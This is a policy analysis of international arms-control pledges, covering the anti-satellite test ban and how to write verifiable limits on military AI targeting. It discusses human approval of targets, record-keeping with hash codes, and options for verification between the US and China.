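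Development of weapons outside the definition has continued. In October 2026 China fired an interceptor from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, according to *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026), which draws on remarks by the American commander in the Pacific and earlier press accounts. It is unclear whether the interceptor hit anything or whether the missile was the real target. *China tested space weapon in October* (ABC News, 2026) described the test as "likely not explosive". If China had made the American pledge, this test would not have broken it, because the weapon started in orbit and was not aimed at a satellite.

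The United States also plans to put interceptors in space as part of its missile shield, Golden Dome. According to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), this would make it the first state to openly deploy weapons in orbit. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, has since disclosed that American weapons are already in orbit. In December 2026 he said the country would "have to start doing testing", but would not say what it would test.

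Washington has not withdrawn the 2022 pledge, but it has stopped mentioning it. In its statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) favoured non-binding measures that do not limit its "freedom to operate in outer space", but did not mention the pledge, its best example of such a measure. In July 2026 it gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not one of them. *Golden Dome*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds no bill in Congress since 2022 that would turn the pledge into law. Congress did pass a similar limit in 1985, barring tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. A year later, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

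### The price of a precise promise

One objection to the anti-satellite pledge is that it required its makers to give up very little. The United States had not carried out such a test for fourteen years and had no evident need for another, and most of the governments that followed had no anti-satellite missiles to test. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because American forces depend on satellites more than any other country's forces do, and debris endangers those satellites. The title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* sums up a common view among specialists. Eric Desautels of the State Department said openly that the pledge would let Washington "reshape the conversation" away from the treaty that Russia and China wanted.

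The objection is largely right about the United States, but it is less convincing about countries that might have wanted to join those that have destroyed a satellite in a test, as India did in 2019. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all have the industry to try, but have promised not to. France and Germany are now interested in lasers that could disable a satellite without breaking it up. That is consistent with their pledge, though they may simply prefer lasers. A Pentagon planner could also argue that even the United States gave something up, because nobody fully trusts a weapon that has never destroyed anything.

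The three declarations seem to show that states comply when a pledge is precise and breaches are visible. The satellite pledge has the clearest definition and the most public kind of breach, and no state has broken it. The guidelines on schools have a clear core and some exceptions, local people can see a breach, and compliance has been mixed. Compliance with the explosive weapons declaration is mostly unknowable because, although the damage is visible, whether an attack was a breach depends on what was "appropriate".

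However, the pledges rank in almost the same order by how easy they are to keep. Hardly any government wanted to destroy a satellite, while armies at war want to use artillery and house soldiers in schools, so the easiest promise to keep was also the most exact. Negotiators may be able to agree on exact wording only when little is at stake. These three cases cannot show whether exact wording or ease of compliance explains the results. The rule on functioning schools comes closest, since it is fairly exact and armies give up something useful each time they obey it. Soldiers broke it in Baghlan within a year of Afghanistan's endorsement, despite the clear wording, but that wording did let the education ministry and Human Rights Watch name the schools and request their return.

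## Writing a limit that others can check

Few declarations on AI are as exact as the guidelines on schools. A clause is checkable if two people who distrust each other, given the same facts, would agree on whether a state had broken it, and if outsiders can get enough of those facts to judge.

### What a clause has to specify

A clause has to settle six things before anyone can call an act a breach.

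| Element | What the clause should settle | A typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose conduct it covers | "Armed forces" leaves out an intelligence agency that flies armed drones, as the CIA has done |
| System | Which software or weapons count | A definition limited to programs that learn from data leaves out programs with fixed rules |
| Act | Building, buying, testing or using | A ban on use alone allows a stockpile |
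| Point in the process | When a human has to act | Approval in the morning may cover every strike until night |
| Exceptions | Which cases fall outside | If the clause lists none, each state supplies its own |
| Evidence | What would show a breach | A test of purpose depends on what somebody was thinking |

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the Geneva experts' draft of 18 December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A headquarters program that marks enemy tanks and a munition that strikes from its list could therefore count as one system, which closes much of the gap between them. The draft also covers weapons whose targets a person has described in advance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added this to ease fears that the verb "identify" would narrow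 the definition. Israel thought "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad. A later draft referred instead to components that "operate together", and according to a UN transcript, Israel told the group that this met several of its concerns.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of its council on AI, says that a prohibited act should be measurable, obviously unacceptable and the same everywhere. It concedes that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because how effective the advice is depends partly on what the user already knows.

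### Narrowing the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends that drafters start a definition by marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable. They would then use case studies to shrink the grey area in between until the remaining ambiguity hardly matters.

The method works well for deciding what an autonomous weapon may attack. Almost everybody accepts an incoming missile as a target, and many governments reject a person. A civilian bus is in the grey area. If it carried soldiers yesterday, it was a lawful target then, but a munition that identifies it by shape may not detect that it carries commuters today. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature",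 such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The bus would then be off limits to these weapons even when it carried soldiers. The ICRC would also ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

An investigator could often check both rules from the wreckage, without knowing what the commander intended. Drafters could then consider the next case, perhaps a farmer's pickup with a machine gun bolted to the back. Governments did not take this approach in Geneva. Earlier drafts contained the restriction to military objectives by nature, but by August 2026 it had been removed, and the ICRC was asking for it to be restored.

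UNODA's programme for the last round of those talks listed four workshops at which delegates would apply the law to realistic scenarios. This is an easy way to find out whether governments mean the same thing by a term, since two delegations that both support "human control" may disagree about how it applies to a scenario. It cannot help much if a government wants the term to stay vague.

### One promise in three versions

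Three cases are useful for testing a promise about AI and force:

- **The fast approval.** A program gives a commander a list of forty targets, and the commander approves all of them in ninety seconds.
- **The ship's gun.** A warship's automatic gun fires at an incoming missile before any sailor could react.
- **The ranking program.** A program ranks five possible strikes and leaves the choice to a general.

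The fast approval is plausible. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that American forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks of war with Iran. Fortune (2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, as saying that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought".

#### A practice standard

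> AI should be used responsibly in decisions on the use of force.

This sentence names no actor and describes no act, and it allows all three cases. The commander can say that engineers tested the program and that a human approved the list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces fighting Iran, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target (Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*), and that statement would more than satisfy this wording.

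Almost any government could sign it. The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, which was slightly firmer.

#### A reserved decision

> A human will make every decision to use force, whatever an AI system recommends.

The promise is now definite, but it gives the wrong result in two of the cases. The commander complies with it despite spending just over two seconds on each target. The ship's gun violates it, although hardly anyone objects to the gun. A navy would reply that the captain made the decision by switching the gun on. But if that counts as making the decision, so does launching a munition that searches for targets for a day over an area eighty kilometres wide.

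The general also complies, even if the program did not display the best option. The early-warning example showed the same weakness in the Lima wording.

This version would lose the support of several military powers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) reports that Russia considers any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate, that Britain wants involvement to vary with the context, and that the United States largely avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons. Adding "appropriate", as the Seoul text did, would regain some of that support, but the clause would then allow nearly everything again.

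#### A prohibition with defined terms

> The armed forces and intelligence agencies of endorsing states will not attack a target that software has selected and no officer has approved. Software "selects" a target by choosing it, listing it or ranking it against others. An officer "approves" a target by spending at least two minutes examining current evidence about it, apart from the software's recommendation, with the power to reject it. A defensive system under a crew's supervision may fire without approval at incoming missiles, rockets, shells and uncrewed aircraft. Each endorsing state will record who approved each target, when, and on what evidence, and will keep the record for five years.

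If the attack goes ahead, the fast approval is now a breach, and the times in the record would prove it. The exception covers the ship's gun but not a fighter with a pilot aboard. The general may use the ranking but has to look at evidence about the target. The clause still does not cover software that discards data before anyone sees it, or a program that recommends whether to go to war.

Two minutes is arbitrary, and an officer can stare at a screen that long without thinking. But the rule would take less labour than an army might claim. Checking 500 targets a day would take under seventeen hours of officers' time, which three people could share. The greater military drawback is that a mobile missile launcher may drive away while an officer checks it.

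The political drawback is greater. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That text is milder than this clause, so probably far fewer than 70 states would sign the clause. The United States, Russia and Israel would be unlikely to sign.

The Geneva text became milder as the chair looked for consensus. A version from November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The December 2025 version says only that such control "is needed" and that states "should ensure" it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that a lack of control no longer led to a prohibition.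 A duty to keep control is harder to check than a ban, because a critic has to measure how much control there was instead of only proving that a described event took place.

A strike in the Iran war shows how useful a record of approvals could be. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strike to an AI targeting system that had processed outdated data. But the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls the role of AI unclear and cites officials who told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. A record of who approved the target, and what that person looked at, would do much to settle the question.

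### Why software is hard to watch

Limits on software can be harder to check than limits on anti-satellite tests, because a test leaves debris that others can track by radar, while a software change may leave no trace that outsiders can detect. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a physicist who works on disarmament, explains that the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and that the difference may lie only in its control software. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive to let a rival inspect that software, and they could replace it after the inspection anyway.

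Software is also easy to copy, so removing a program from one headquarters is little evidence that it is gone from others. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control with China, argues that states cannot count and cap AI the way they can a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose capability.

Inspection is uncommon even in arms control, where the objects are easier to see than AI systems. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

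### Checking an attack afterwards

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that inspectors should stop trying to prove what a weapon cannot do and check what it did. Their scheme has four steps:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw and ordered, and the weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash code, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
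3. An international body collects the codes, while the state keeps the records.
4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the body asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or after a complaint. If they produce the same codes, nobody has edited them.

For the prohibition drafted above, this would show whether the officer had two minutes and which images were on the screen. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. A state could still leave an attack out of the system, so inspectors would have to look for signs such as reactions too fast for a human, or more groups of drones than the available operators could handle. Altmann acknowledges that weapons that destroy themselves need different rules, and that researchers still have to study ways of cheating.

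Wreckage can also help show whether a drone operated autonomously. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that a drone with no means of receiving commands very probably did, while one without a specialised AI chip very probably did not. But military drones may encrypt their data or self-destruct, and several hundred drones moving together may only be following programmed routes. Kallenborn presents forensics as one source of clues among several.

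None of this evidence helps much with the fast approval. A bomb leaves the same crater whether an analyst or a program chose the target, so outsiders depend on leaks, witnesses and the army's own records. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests limited software inspections to establish whether any AI in a system could control a regulated function. Such inspections might suit a missile launcher with one firing circuit but would be much harder in a headquarters where dozens of programs exchange data.

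### Checking the largest AI systems

Most recent technical work concerns the training and mass use of the most advanced models, which require large data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check a state's claims about them:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
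- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Each method could in principle verify compliance alone, and a state that evaded one would still have to evade the rest. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that controls its staff. Many of the technical methods "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for immature technology.

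These methods could support a threshold for dangerous models, like the one ministers promised in Seoul. They are little help in checking limits on military use, because Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and a program that ranks targets can run on far less computing power.

Better monitoring may also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty and spying a government would accept, not a scientific measurement. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

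Daley expects limits on AI to meet the same problem, but worse. A monitor who checks a data centre also learns how fast a rival can build models and where its bottlenecks are. The rival therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Daley proposes that states jointly test what each method detects and what else it reveals before they take up negotiating positions. The advice is sound, but it assumes that both sides want an agreement.

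### What outsiders can examine now

Governments could show how they intend to use AI by opening five kinds of ordinary documents and practices to each other or to a trusted third party. They would not have to wait for new technology to do this.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Whether orders require an officer to approve each target | Secret or wartime exceptions |
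| Procurement rules | Whether the army demanded a record of approvals and a way to reject targets | Whether users switch these off |
| Training records | Whether officers practised rejecting bad recommendations | What they do under fire |
| Test procedures | Which errors the army looked for | How the system performs in unfamiliar conditions |
| Joint exercises | How long officers take over each target | What happens when no visitor is watching |

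Procurement is probably the most underrated of these. According to a SIPRI briefing listed by UNODA, it is when armed forces specify how people and machines will work together, and when they carry out legal reviews. A requirement in a contract is also harder to reinterpret later than a principle in a speech. For test procedures, the relevant standards are already partly public because much military AI, as Perry World House notes, has commercial origins. An agreement can therefore refer to those standards without exposing a secret programme.

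The Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and accept observers and inspections, gives governments a model for checking a limit during exercises. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on it for similar measures on AI. Observers at an exercise could time how long officers take to check targets before approving them. This would be useful even though an army can behave well while it is being watched, because an officer who has never practised a two-minute check is unlikely to carry one out in a war.

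### Proposals for the United States and China

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the incident channel and dialogue of September 2026 have no provision for verification or enforcement. They would therefore not show whether either side keeps humans in control.

CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, goes further. It recommends that American and Chinese experts work out in concrete terms what human control of nuclear weapons requires, and that the talks also cover conventional weapons. The experts could discuss what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's drone ship collides with the other's. Agreed answers would help each side tell an accident from an attack and would supply the definitions that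 the Lima and Shenzhen statements lack.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising. This may be easier than defining human control, because a state can say what alarms it about a rival's system without describing its own. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) calls for declarations of principle, notification of incidents and joint verification. The first two are feasible, since both governments have already made statements and agreed on a channel. Joint verification would be new, and Altmann's hash codes may be the least intrusive way to start. Altmann suggests that states could use them before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. A state could then answer an accusation by releasing its record of one attack, and the intermediary could confirm it was genuine.

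### The case for vagueness

Diplomats often leave a term undefined on purpose so that rivals who would never agree on its meaning can still agree on the word. When the Geneva experts were finishing their final report in September 2026, Türkiye said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript.

The nuclear statements are a stronger example. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, as well as India and Pakistan, had affirmed human control in some form by July 2026. The United States promises a human "in the loop", Britain "human political control", and Russia a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment. The Association finds no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major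 nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. Several of the statements might not exist if one of these governments had insisted on definitions first.

If a declaration's terms are undefined, each government can claim to comply, whatever it does. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That is a fair complaint, but "decisive role" has no clear legal definition either. Vague promises can also make people feel safer than they are. A leader who believes that a rival keeps humans in control may not ask what the rival's early-warning software does.

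Vague wording also does not reliably attract the powers it is meant to bring in. The United States and China both stayed out of the 2026 REAIM text, even though it was loosely worded. According to the journalist Jin Liang, as summarised by Geopolitechs, the generality of the provisions helped to put off both governments.

Vague wording is easier to defend as a first step if the same governments go on to discuss specific cases. They could leave "human control" undefined and attach a short list of acts that everyone agrees would violate it. For the United States and China, the list might begin with connecting a missile-warning system directly to nuclear launchers and letting an uncrewed vessel fire on a crewed ship without an officer's approval of the target. Both governments could accept these entries without explaining how their command systems work. It would be much harder for them to agree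 on how long an officer must spend on each target.
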